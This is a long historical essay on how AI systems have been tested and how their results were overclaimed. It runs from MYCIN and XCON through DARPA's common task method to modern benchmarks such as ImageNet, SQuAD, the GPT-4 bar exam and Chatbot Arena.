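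Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student each wrote a prescription for every case. They worked from the same written summary that the researchers used to run MYCIN, and they could look things up, with no time limit. The researchers added MYCIN's prescription and the treatment that the county hospital's doctors had given. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then received the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a standard format. They did not know that a computer had written one of them. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

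| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

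Experts judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, which some retellings misreport as 65% correct. The experts often disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN recommended, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's advice. No prescription could have satisfied all eight, so a score of 65% was better than it looks.

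This was a fairer comparison than most of those behind recent human-level claims. The people were specialists with the same information as the machine and plenty of time, and the judges were blind. The comparison supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists at choosing drugs for difficult meningitis cases from a written summary, but not that it was better. MYCIN was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member, and it tied with the county hospital on the number of cases in which most judges accepted the treatment.

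Yu and colleagues wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability". Ten cases are too few to show that, because a program that missed a treatable organism in one out of ten such cases would still have a 35% chance of getting through ten without a miss. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the small number of cases was the study's main limitation. They also mentioned that the team had tried the program on several hundred other cases, but without the blind panel.

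### Why doctors did not use it

Nobody used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could have tried it in a clinic with little extra work, but were sure that doctors would reject it. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

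The developers stopped active research on MYCIN in late 1978, partly because they preferred to start on a new program, two of the team's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money for extending the rules was hard to get. Within five years a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's advice was badly out of date.

The blind test could not have revealed any of this, because the researchers had prepared the summaries and run the program themselves. The developers had assumed that doctors would adopt a tool that met a proven need and performed well, which *Major Lessons from This Work* calls naive in retrospect. Before writing their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, they studied how Stanford's cancer clinic worked. ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes of a doctor's time and replaced a form the doctor would otherwise have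 filled in by hand. The clinic began limited use of it in 1981.

MYCIN's reputation kept growing after the program was obsolete. A much later medical review, *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*, credits it with outperforming physicians and effectively reducing unnecessary use of antibiotics. The second claim resembles a result in the 1979 study, where the hospital's doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight. MYCIN recommended fewer drugs, but only on paper, for patients whose treatment was long over, and it can't have reduced antibiotic use because nobody used the program.

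Researchers still use the same kind of test. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, a recent study of urinary infections in Lima, reports that where doctors' choices differed from an AI system's, a blinded panel mostly preferred the system's. It says that this does not amount to overall clinical superiority, and recommends trials that measure what happens to patients.

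### XCON

XCON, the program that persuaded companies to buy expert systems, checked computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers assemble a VAX computer from about 420 components, and many orders left out something essential or combined parts that would not work together. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program to check them. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the 1984 panel) offered to try rules instead. He called the program R1, and XCON was DEC's name for it. Under one of his rules, if a certain interface module still needed a place and a suitable rack had enough free slots, the program would check for room on the panel.

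According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, a prototype with about 250 rules took three person-months to write and could configure simple orders. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules. (Communications of the ACM gives 480 configuration rules for the first release, which probably leaves out rules for other tasks.) McDermott was surprised that the basic task took about 250 rules and special situations took another 500. A demonstration of the prototype on simple orders would have suggested that the work was nearly finished.

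DEC then tested the program on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than people normally worked out when they configured a system. At least 38 orders, or 76%, therefore had no mistakes, compared with the 75% McDermott had promised. However, he and DEC's engineers corrected the program after each batch, so no version was tested on more than ten new orders.

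Rushby (1988) reports in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, written for NASA, that a year after DEC had accepted R1 for routine use, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed its detailed layouts. Rushby blames the choice of test cases. The original plan called for 50 new orders in every round, but DEC cut this to the last ten received. Many of these were trivial, and nobody looked for hard ones. The experts also disagreed about how to configure a system. McDermott later conceded that R1 "was still a very inexperienced configurer" at the end of validation.

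The program got better because DEC kept paying people to improve it. Polit, one of DEC's own AI staff, says in *R1 And Beyond* that the company's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. It had about 1,000 rules when they took over and 2,500 when Polit wrote. After seven years it had 6,200, and Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year. XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits it with 80,000 orders by 1986 and an accuracy of 95% to 98%.

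DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Middlesex University puts XCON's savings at $25 million. Neither figure comes with a calculation. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. Even if each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be about $12 million, so DEC probably still came out well ahead. XCON was a success, but its early test results did little to explain why. It succeeded because DEC sold large numbers of complicated machines, mistakes in orders were expensive, and the company could afford the maintenance staff.

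### The boom

Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems cited XCON. Peter Hart, who founded one of the new AI companies, remembered that another seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three. Two companies grew out of MIT to sell expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

Governments joined in because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in television sets and motorcycles, unless Washington paid for "a kind of space shuttle program" for expert systems. Britain started the Alvey programme and Europe started ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA assumed that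 existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. It planned to combine these technologies in a self-driving vehicle as a test case.

Cyc was the most ambitious project. Douglas Lenat wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge that programs such as MYCIN lacked, by having people type in the contents of an encyclopedia and the common sense needed to read one. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. An American industrial consortium created to counter the Japanese threat paid for the work. Lenat had at least identified the right problem, since a program that knew where amniotic fluid comes from would not have accepted McCarthy's patient. But his forecast assumed that the program would eventually stop needing people to write rules, and nobody had evidence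 that it would. Cyc now has some 30 million rules and still needs people to write them. According to Communications of the ACM, part of the trouble may have been that nobody could make so large a body of knowledge consistent.

### Drew McDermott's warning

In 1984 the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was starting to feel like a trade show. Drew McDermott opened its panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a "deep unease" among researchers that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He outlined a worst case for five years later, and some parts of it came true more fully than others.

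He imagined the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsing because its autonomous vehicles failed. DARPA abandoned the vehicle project at the end of 1987, and its leaders quietly shifted their computing research to high-performance numerical machines. But the programme's work on speech recognition went well, and the driving research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars. He also imagined the Fifth Generation project failing and the Japanese government immediately giving up on computing. The project did not deliver the conversational computers it had promised, but it ran for its planned ten years.

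He also imagined that every startup would fail, and most of the expert system industry did disappear within a few years. *AI memories*, a post on the software-industry history blog Software Memories, judges that the vendors together achieved little, though it lists successes in credit decisions at American Express and in airline scheduling and maintenance. Finally, he predicted that researchers would rename their projects, and many did. Work on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, while the phrase "artificial intelligence" became rarer in print for two decades. South Korea escaped the slump, and its AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

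McDermott had called this scenario unlikely, so his forecast was only partly right. But he had recognized that the field was vulnerable because its funding depended on a few highly visible projects, which relied on methods that had worked only in narrow settings.

### Why the market collapsed

Cheaper hardware is a good explanation for the failure of the Lisp machine companies. By the late 1980s ordinary workstations ran Lisp fast enough that most customers no longer needed to pay for a special processor. But cheaper hardware does not explain the decline of expert system software well, because that software should have sold better once it ran on cheaper computers.

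Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the scaling back of Strategic Computing and may explain why DARPA dropped some projects sooner than it otherwise would have. But insurance companies and manufacturers, which did not need DARPA's money to buy expert systems, lost interest too.

Communications of the ACM blames the failure of expert systems mostly on upkeep. Companies bought software that was supposed to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire a new kind of scarce expert to maintain it. The boom had already pushed up wages for these new experts. The magazine compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came to market in those years through startups with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, so a general loss of demand for new software can't explain why expert systems failed.

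Brittle performance and maintenance cost are hard to separate, because a company that found its expert system failing on unusual cases had to pay someone to write more rules. DEC paid for thousands of extra rules to handle special situations where its program failed, and each new rule made the next change harder. DEC could bear the cost because it had so many orders to process, but a company that wanted advice on a few hundred loans a year could not. This is the most convincing account of the commercial collapse, but it rests mainly on one unusually well-documented company, and no one has compared maintenance costs across the firms that gave up on expert systems.

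### Rushby's report to NASA

In 1988 NASA was considering "intelligent cockpit aids", expert systems that would diagnose faults in flight and advise pilots on matters such as fuel, but none existed yet. John Rushby of SRI International, who later wrote with Bloomfield on the assurance of modern AI, reviewed ways to justify trusting such systems.

Assurance staff normally compare a program with a written statement of what it must do. Expert systems usually had no such statement, because developers changed the rules until the program seemed to work, so users might not notice when a finished system failed. Almost any diagnosis, for example, can look reasonable until a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic takes the engine apart. Very similar inputs could also produce very different outputs, so it was risky to conclude from one successful test that the program would handle a similar case.

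Reading the rules was not a sufficient check either. Rushby gives an example that includes these four:

- if P or Q, then A
- if Q or R, then B
- if A, then D
- if B, then not D

An expert system's rules can conflict even when no two of them contradict each other, and XCON had thousands of rules. Suppose a program has the rules "if Q then A", "if Q then B", "if A then D" and "if B then not D". If Q is true, the program will conclude both D and not D. The checking tools of the time mostly compared rules in pairs and would have missed this.

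### What a system must do, and what it must never do

Rushby's main proposal was to split requirements into two kinds, so that developers could not use the vague ones as an excuse for not writing down the rest. Service requirements cover things like input formats, speed and the explanations a user can ask for. Developers can state and test these as strictly as they would for a payroll program. Competency requirements cover what depends on knowledge or human skill, such as diagnosing faults in a machine as well as the factory's experts do.

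He then divided competency into desired competency, which is how well the system is expected to perform, and minimum competency, which is how badly it is allowed to perform. His example was AALPS, an SRI program that planned how to load an army division's tanks and helicopters onto transport aircraft. Nobody could say exactly what the best loading plan was, or prove that a given plan was the best. But crews sometimes dropped the equipment by parachute, and the aircraft had to stay balanced as they moved heavy loads to the door, a precise requirement that a separate program can check.

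As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft weighs 60 tonnes and balances at its midpoint, and a 10-tonne vehicle stands two metres in front of that point. The combined centre of gravity is 10 × 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.3 metres, in front of the midpoint. When the crew roll the vehicle to a door ten metres behind the midpoint, the centre of gravity moves to about 1.4 metres behind it. A plan that is safe at take-off can therefore be dangerous halfway through a drop. The checking program only has to repeat this calculation for each stage and reject any plan that takes the centre of gravity outside its limits. This guard works however strange the reasoning of the program that produced the plan.

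Rushby thought that critical users would accept AI software more because of such guarantees about its worst behaviour than because of informal evidence of how well it performed. He made the point again that year in a workshop paper, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), which opens by replacing the question of how well a system works with "how badly can it fail?" The tests of MYCIN and XCON had mostly shown that the programs could perform like experts, MYCIN on ten cases and XCON on 50 orders, and gave little idea of how often they would do something terrible. Rushby suggested that testers could run many more cases if they looked only for implausible answers, because a specialist can spot an absurd prescription much faster than they can grade a good one.

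The idea works best where a bad outcome is easy to recognise from the output. For MYCIN, a guard could have blocked any drug to which the patient was allergic, but it could not have ensured that the drugs covered every treatable infection without making the diagnosis itself. Rushby hoped only that developers could "sometimes" define minimum competency precisely, and he expected this to be easiest for programs that search for the best of many valid solutions.

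### Experts as the standard of comparison

Often the only way to assess desired competency was to compare the program with people, and Rushby, drawing on earlier work by several builders of expert systems, set out how to do this properly. Before anyone starts building the system, evaluators must agree on whether the standard is the true answer or the answer an expert would give from the same information, and they must keep to that choice. Otherwise a developer can pick whichever standard looks best after seeing the results. Judges should not know which answers come from the computer, since their opinion of computers may affect their scoring. The target should also be realistic. If experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, nobody should expect a program to agree with one of them 90% of the time.

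Where engineers have a good mathematical model, they can test a program without experts. To test a program that diagnoses electrical circuits, they can insert a fault into a simulated circuit, give the resulting symptoms to the program and see whether it finds the fault. A computer can repeat this thousands of times, and the right answer is always known.

Rushby's most awkward finding for the builders of expert systems came from psychology. Since the 1950s psychologists had compared experts with linear models, which are weighted sums like the perceptron's. In one experiment judges predicted the grades of students at the University of Oregon. The correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 1 would be perfect, were:

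| Source of the predictions | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Expert judges | 0.37 |
| Linear models fitted to the judges' own predictions | 0.43 |
| Linear models with random weights | 0.51 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Linear model fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

A model of an expert's judgments can beat the expert because people are inconsistent and the model applies the same weights every time. Linear models do especially well when a higher value of each input always points towards the same result and all the measurements are noisy. Under those conditions, an expert system that matches the experts may be no better than a sum done on paper.

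Rushby knew of only one study that compared an expert system directly with linear models, and it concerned forecasts of hailstorm severity. On 75 storms, six of the seven linear models that imitated human forecasters beat the expert system, and so did a linear model of the expert system itself. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system narrowly beat the best linear model, with a skill score of 0.38 against 0.36. Rushby proposed linear models as a minimum standard, so that nobody would pay for a complex system that could not clearly beat one. They could also save experts time in testing, because the experts would mainly need to examine cases where the model and the system disagreed.

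This was a useful check on claims of human-level performance, but it did not settle whether expert systems were worth having. Rushby pointed out that a linear model can't explain its results or detect that a case is exceptional. MYCIN's task of choosing a combination of drugs is also hard to reduce to a single sum.

Rushby's most radical recommendation was that critical applications should stop using sets of rules not supported by a causal model. That standard would have ruled out MYCIN, even though it did at least as well as the Stanford faculty in a blind test. Rushby accepted that human experts often have no explicit model of their subject either, but replied that people also have common sense, and that society tolerates mistakes from them that it does not tolerate from machines with serious jobs. The second reason is weaker than the first. If a machine fails less often and less badly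 than the people it replaces, it is hard to see why patients should prefer the people. But nobody had evidence that any expert system met that condition, and Rushby found no systematic failure data for AI software of any kind.

### Validation in practice

In 1987, Christopher Green and Marlene Keyes attributed the lack of validation evidence for expert systems to a circular problem: nobody required validation because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody had done it because nobody required it.

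NASA tried to break this circle. In *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, written for the agency's Goddard Space Flight Center, Gilstrap identified missing requirements as the main obstacle. Goddard's development method had recommended but not required written requirements, and Gilstrap announced that they would become compulsory for highly critical projects. But the method would offer only guidelines on which tests to run because, as in the circle Green and Keyes described, there was too little experience of validating expert systems to set standards.

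IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center surveyed projects in NASA, other agencies and companies to see what developers did, as French, Culbert and Hamilton report in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*. The expert systems in use were generally less accurate or reliable than their users and developers had expected. It was unclear from the survey whether the systems were bad or the expectations too high. Fewer than half the projects had any written requirements. More than 60% had trouble judging how much of a system their tests covered, but interviews showed that many developers did not know the standard techniques for this. They were often specialists in the system's subject with little programming experience.

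The team developed a four-day course on validation and taught it several times. When they contacted some of the students weeks later, most had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned. So the team worked directly with two projects and tried to apply Rushby's distinctions.

One was a program that helped flight controllers monitor the space shuttle's electrical systems. Its developers had been testing it with scripted simulations and about ten special cases, and considered it finished if it passed. French and colleagues helped the developers separate competency from service requirements, and persuaded them to simulate at least one failure of every electrical line the program monitored and to record errors by severity, with a missed failure ranked worst. When the consultants left after six to eight months, the developers had draft documents but had not begun formal testing, and they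 do not seem to have kept to the plan.

The other project was to assess prototypes for the control centre of Space Station Freedom, a planned American space station. French and colleagues intended to check whether each prototype met minimum requirements for service and competency, and then to run it under working conditions to estimate the average time between failures. The station's design had changed so much by the time the prototypes were ready that none reached that stage.

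French and colleagues rated their results as moderately successful at best. Neither project got as far as testing its minimum competency requirements, so the two provide almost no evidence on whether such requirements make a system safer. They do show why the idea was slow to spread. On the shuttle project, the expert, programmer and user were usually the same person, a flight controller who thought inspections were too expensive and saw requirements as an enemy. Neither project had a process that required anyone to continue validation after the consultants left.

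## Benchmarks as a check on overclaiming and as a source of it

While NASA's consultants struggled to get expert systems tested at all, speech researchers were taking regular tests commissioned by the Pentagon. They accepted the tests after nearly twenty years of trouble with funders that began with a letter from John Pierce of Bell Labs, ALPAC's chairman.

### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

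Pierce's letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", appeared in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America in 1969. Its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reprints in a timeline of the field, reads: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." In 1960, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider had estimated that computers would achieve significant speech recognition by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. Pierce compared the field's appeal to the appeal of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, quote his explanation: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

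Pierce also had a scientific argument. People catch only some of the sounds in a conversation and guess the rest from their knowledge of the language and the subject. Furui (2015) summarises one of his examples, in which a native speaker of English on a noisy train can follow talk that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine could not transcribe ordinary speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. The programs of the time recognised about 95% of words when a few people spoke from a small vocabulary, and he saw no economic use for that.

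Pierce also criticized researchers' methods. He thought they were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments, and had gained no clear and certain knowledge. Nobody could learn much from one group's 95% score on its own recordings, because another group's words and speakers might have been harder to recognize.

Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it only several years later, when a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT took it up. Pierce had run no tests himself, and he was partly right. Good recognisers since then have depended on knowledge of what people are likely to say, but simple statistics about which words follow which supplied much of that knowledge, and the recognisers of the 1990s had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence.

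### ARPA's speech programme and Harpy

Lawrence Roberts, who ran computing research at ARPA (as DARPA was then called), started a speech programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and Allen Newell, cut this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. They also required the system to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

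These were unusually precise targets for AI research, and Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, nominally met them. It accepted a 1,000-word vocabulary from five speakers and got 91% of sentences right, according to the steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977). Harpy answered requests about a collection of abstracts, and its builders wrote a grammar that listed every form a request could take. They compiled the grammar and the pronunciation of each word into one large network. Harpy searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, dropping unpromising paths as it went.

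Much of Harpy's accuracy came from its grammar, which allowed only about 33 of the 1,000 words to come next at an average point in a sentence. A rival system from Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) allowed nearly 200, and it understood fewer than half of its test sentences. The targets specified the size of the vocabulary but not how predictable the sentences could be, so the two scores were not enough to tell which group had the better recogniser. Training for a specific task also affected scores. Hearsay-I, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, but only 21% on chess moves, for which its builders had trained it carefully.

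ARPA and the researchers had never agreed in detail on how to test the systems, and when the results came in, they argued about whether the tests had been fair. Some of ARPA's managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it in 1976 without paying for the second five years. Having a numerical target did not protect the researchers, because the two sides had not agreed on what would count as meeting it.

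The research did lead to products. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon during the programme, wrote a recogniser called Dragon that used hidden Markov models. These treat speech as a chain of unseen states, and learn from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound or lead to another state. The Bakers later founded a company that released dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997.

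### The common task method

Before the mid-1980s, DARPA's managers had few reliable ways to judge the AI research they paid for. According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson quote, grant holders kept a "code of silence" about each other's weaknesses. Managers who lacked the technical background to assess the work watched speakers for "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

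DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Koch and Peterson credit one manager, Allen Sears, with proposing a regular competition in 1985, and another, Charles Wayne, with organising the first in 1987. The procedure became known as the common task method:

1. The sponsor chooses a task, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud, and a formula for scoring it.
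2. Every team receives the same recordings and transcripts for developing its system.
3. A neutral body keeps a second set of recordings hidden. For speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST.
4. The teams run their systems on the hidden recordings, and the neutral body scores the output automatically.
5. The teams meet to compare results and explain their methods, and the sponsor repeats the contest with new recordings.

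The usual score for speech is the word error rate,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

where *S* is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the speaker said. Suppose an engineer says "do not open the valve". A system that prints "do not open a valve" has made one error in five words, and so has a system that prints "do open the valve". Both have an error rate of 20%, though only the second might flood the building.

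This score was crude, but it settled an argument between supporters of statistical methods and supporters of hand-written rules. In 1987 a hidden Markov model from BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon. The next year five more teams entered, and the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system.

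### Why researchers came to defend it

Kenneth Church, a language researcher who lived through the change, calls Wayne's method "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, thinks no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Wayne had to persuade both government buyers and researchers. The buyers repeated Pierce's line that nobody can turn water into gasoline, whatever they measure, and the researchers complained that the method was like being in first grade again.

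A columnist in Communications of the ACM describes the kind of demonstration that the method was designed to prevent. An industry expert dictated to his computer, which transcribed every word correctly, and he predicted that keyboards would hardly matter within a couple of years. When the columnist tried a remark about the weather, the output didn't look like English. A hidden test with unfamiliar speakers would have exposed the problem before the expert made his prediction.

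Researchers also fooled each other about which problems were solved. When Church began work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues told him that this problem and the rest of syntax were already solved. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) compares the grant system of those years to a pyramid scheme, because researchers declared a grant's problems solved when it ended and promised something harder in the next proposal. At a 1988 conference, Church nervously presented a program for the supposedly solved labelling problem, and the audience was pleased to see something that worked.

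Church and Hestness also report how Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, explains the method's success. Funders could see progress from year to year, so they kept paying. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, because with automatic scoring they could see at once whether a change had helped. Groups with no DARPA money joined in because the shared data and the meetings were valuable in themselves.

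The effects were large in speech research. The National Research Council found that all participants quickly adopted the best-performing techniques, which soon appeared in products. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) described ten years of remarkable progress, with many useful applications in reach. But the systems were still much worse than people, and even a little noise could severely degrade their performance.

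Translation gained an automatic score in 2002. Where ALPAC had relied on panels of readers, the new measure, BLEU, compares a machine's output with several human translations of the same text. If *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human version, the score is

*b* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^¼

where *b* is a penalty for output that is too short. A program can compute this in seconds, and for the systems its inventors examined it agreed well with human ratings. When researchers began tuning systems automatically to raise the score, Church and Hestness expected the tuning to find bad translations that scored well. They report that it worked remarkably well instead. In 2005 Google's statistical system came first in NIST's translation contest, and the company opened its public translation service the following year.

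Systems did much better in these contests than on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about, a weakness the organisers knew about. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap", after Jack Godfrey, the speech researcher who noticed it, and blame it mostly on test data that resembles the training data too closely. Users bring new topics, new slang and worse microphones. A hidden test prevents cheating but does not close this gap if the hidden recordings come from the same source as the public ones.

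Forecasts were too optimistic even when scores were reported honestly. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that he and many other speech researchers of the 1990s thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades.

### The test result becomes the publicity

As benchmarks spread, many lost the protections that had made Wayne's contests trustworthy. Researchers put datasets online, including the test sets, and scored their own systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that machine learning researchers published test sets even though statisticians recommended keeping them locked away. Companies also found that contests against human opponents worked very well on television.

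In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two best-known champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Over two games it won $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600. It had also won about 71% of its practice games against other strong former contestants, so the televised win was not just luck. Watson received each clue as text and could press the buzzer faster than a person. It could also stay silent when its confidence was low, but when the rules forced it to answer a question about US cities, it wrongly chose Toronto.

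The day after the broadcast, IBM announced that it would apply the technology to health care and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. The quiz result was sound, but it provided almost no evidence about oncology. The quiz tested whether Watson could find a short, known answer in a large body of text, whereas a cancer specialist has to work from incomplete notes, weigh conflicting studies, and choose a treatment without a known correct answer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and never used it to treat patients, according to a university audit. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that the trainers of another product, Watson for Oncology, had used a small number of invented cases, and that specialists had found some of its advice unsafe and incorrect. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

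**ImageNet.** AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five guesses. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls this result the widely acknowledged starting point of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Koch and Peterson note that the design was nearly identical to a network from 1989. The main novelty was size. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with about 10,000 in the older network, and ran on graphics cards made for video games.

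People concluded from this contest and its successors that larger networks with more data would keep improving, which events have confirmed. They also concluded that the programs could see, though the contest had measured only how well programs assign labels to one collection of photographs. In 2015 Microsoft announced that a network had surpassed human-level performance, with an error rate of 4.94% against 5.1% for people. The human figure came mainly from one researcher who had labelled 1,500 images. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that researchers promoted the size of ImageNet as evidence of general ability, which led to unsupported claims about "visual understanding".

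The claim that AlphaGo played Go better than people was well supported. In March 2016 the program, from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Five games against one player would normally be thin evidence, as Samuel's single win at checkers was, but an improved version won 60 online games against professionals without a loss, and in 2017 it won all three games against the world's top-ranked player.

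DeepMind also hoped that the general methods behind its Go program would one day help with climate models and complex diseases. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but nobody can replay a patient's illness that way. The company later made a large contribution to biology, but with a program designed quite differently.

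In January 2018, Newsweek reported that robots could now read better than humans, "putting millions of jobs at risk". This and other headlines that month, some of which Mitchell collected, were based on results from a benchmark called SQuAD. A program received a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and had to mark the words in the paragraph that answered it. Alibaba's program matched the answer key exactly on 82.44% of questions and Microsoft's on 82.65%, while people scored 82.30%. On a second measure, which gave partial credit for overlapping words, people still led with 91.2% against about 88.6%.

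The word "read" was very misleading here because the public associates it with understanding. Language researchers have used it for decades as a technical term that makes no claim about thought, as Wilson (2025) explains in *NLP Meets the World*. The programs could find an answer that was certain to be in the paragraph, but they didn't have to notice when the answer was missing or connect one chapter of a book with another.

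When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers. Other researchers have disputed that ranking. In the same report, GPT-4 ranked below the fifth percentile in a programming contest and scored 2 out of 5 in English literature. OpenAI also wrote that the model was less capable than people in many real situations. Much of the publicity was about the bar exam, and some of it treated the pass as evidence that the model could do a lawyer's job. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts, while a lawyer often has to get them from a client who has forgotten or is hiding some of them.

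In all five cases the measured result was roughly right, apart from the ranking on the bar exam. The exaggeration came afterwards, when someone described a narrow task with a broad verb such as "diagnose", "see" or "read". In the Georgetown demonstration, by contrast, the output itself was misleading.

### What benchmarks did to the field

Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of how researchers came to organise their work around scores. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST officials who had introduced the contests, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They argue that early AI consisted of rival schools that could not agree on what a good theory was, so researchers used impressive demonstrations to keep their funding. Benchmarks let them settle disputes without agreeing on a theory.

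For about twenty years several methods competed on fairly equal terms, and researchers still valued qualities other than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods needed little data. Then tables of accuracy replaced most of these curves. After 2013 papers about neural networks multiplied, while the number about rival methods stayed flat even though the field was growing fast. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. If researchers need a high score to publish, their safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

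The publication counts show when the change happened but not why. Koch and Peterson say that cheap graphics cards, large datasets and the wealth of technology companies contributed. A simpler explanation is that neural networks were much better, and researchers in any field will abandon a method that keeps performing worse. The interviews support the more modest conclusion that a field that rewards accuracy will achieve it but may neglect qualities its tests don't measure. These include predictable behaviour and an explanation of errors, which matter to someone who has to vouch for a system.

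### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, tried to avoid fixed tests altogether. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, the site expects it to win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

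so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes. Companies advertised their places on this leaderboard, and journalists treated it as the standard ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates ratings even if the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them.

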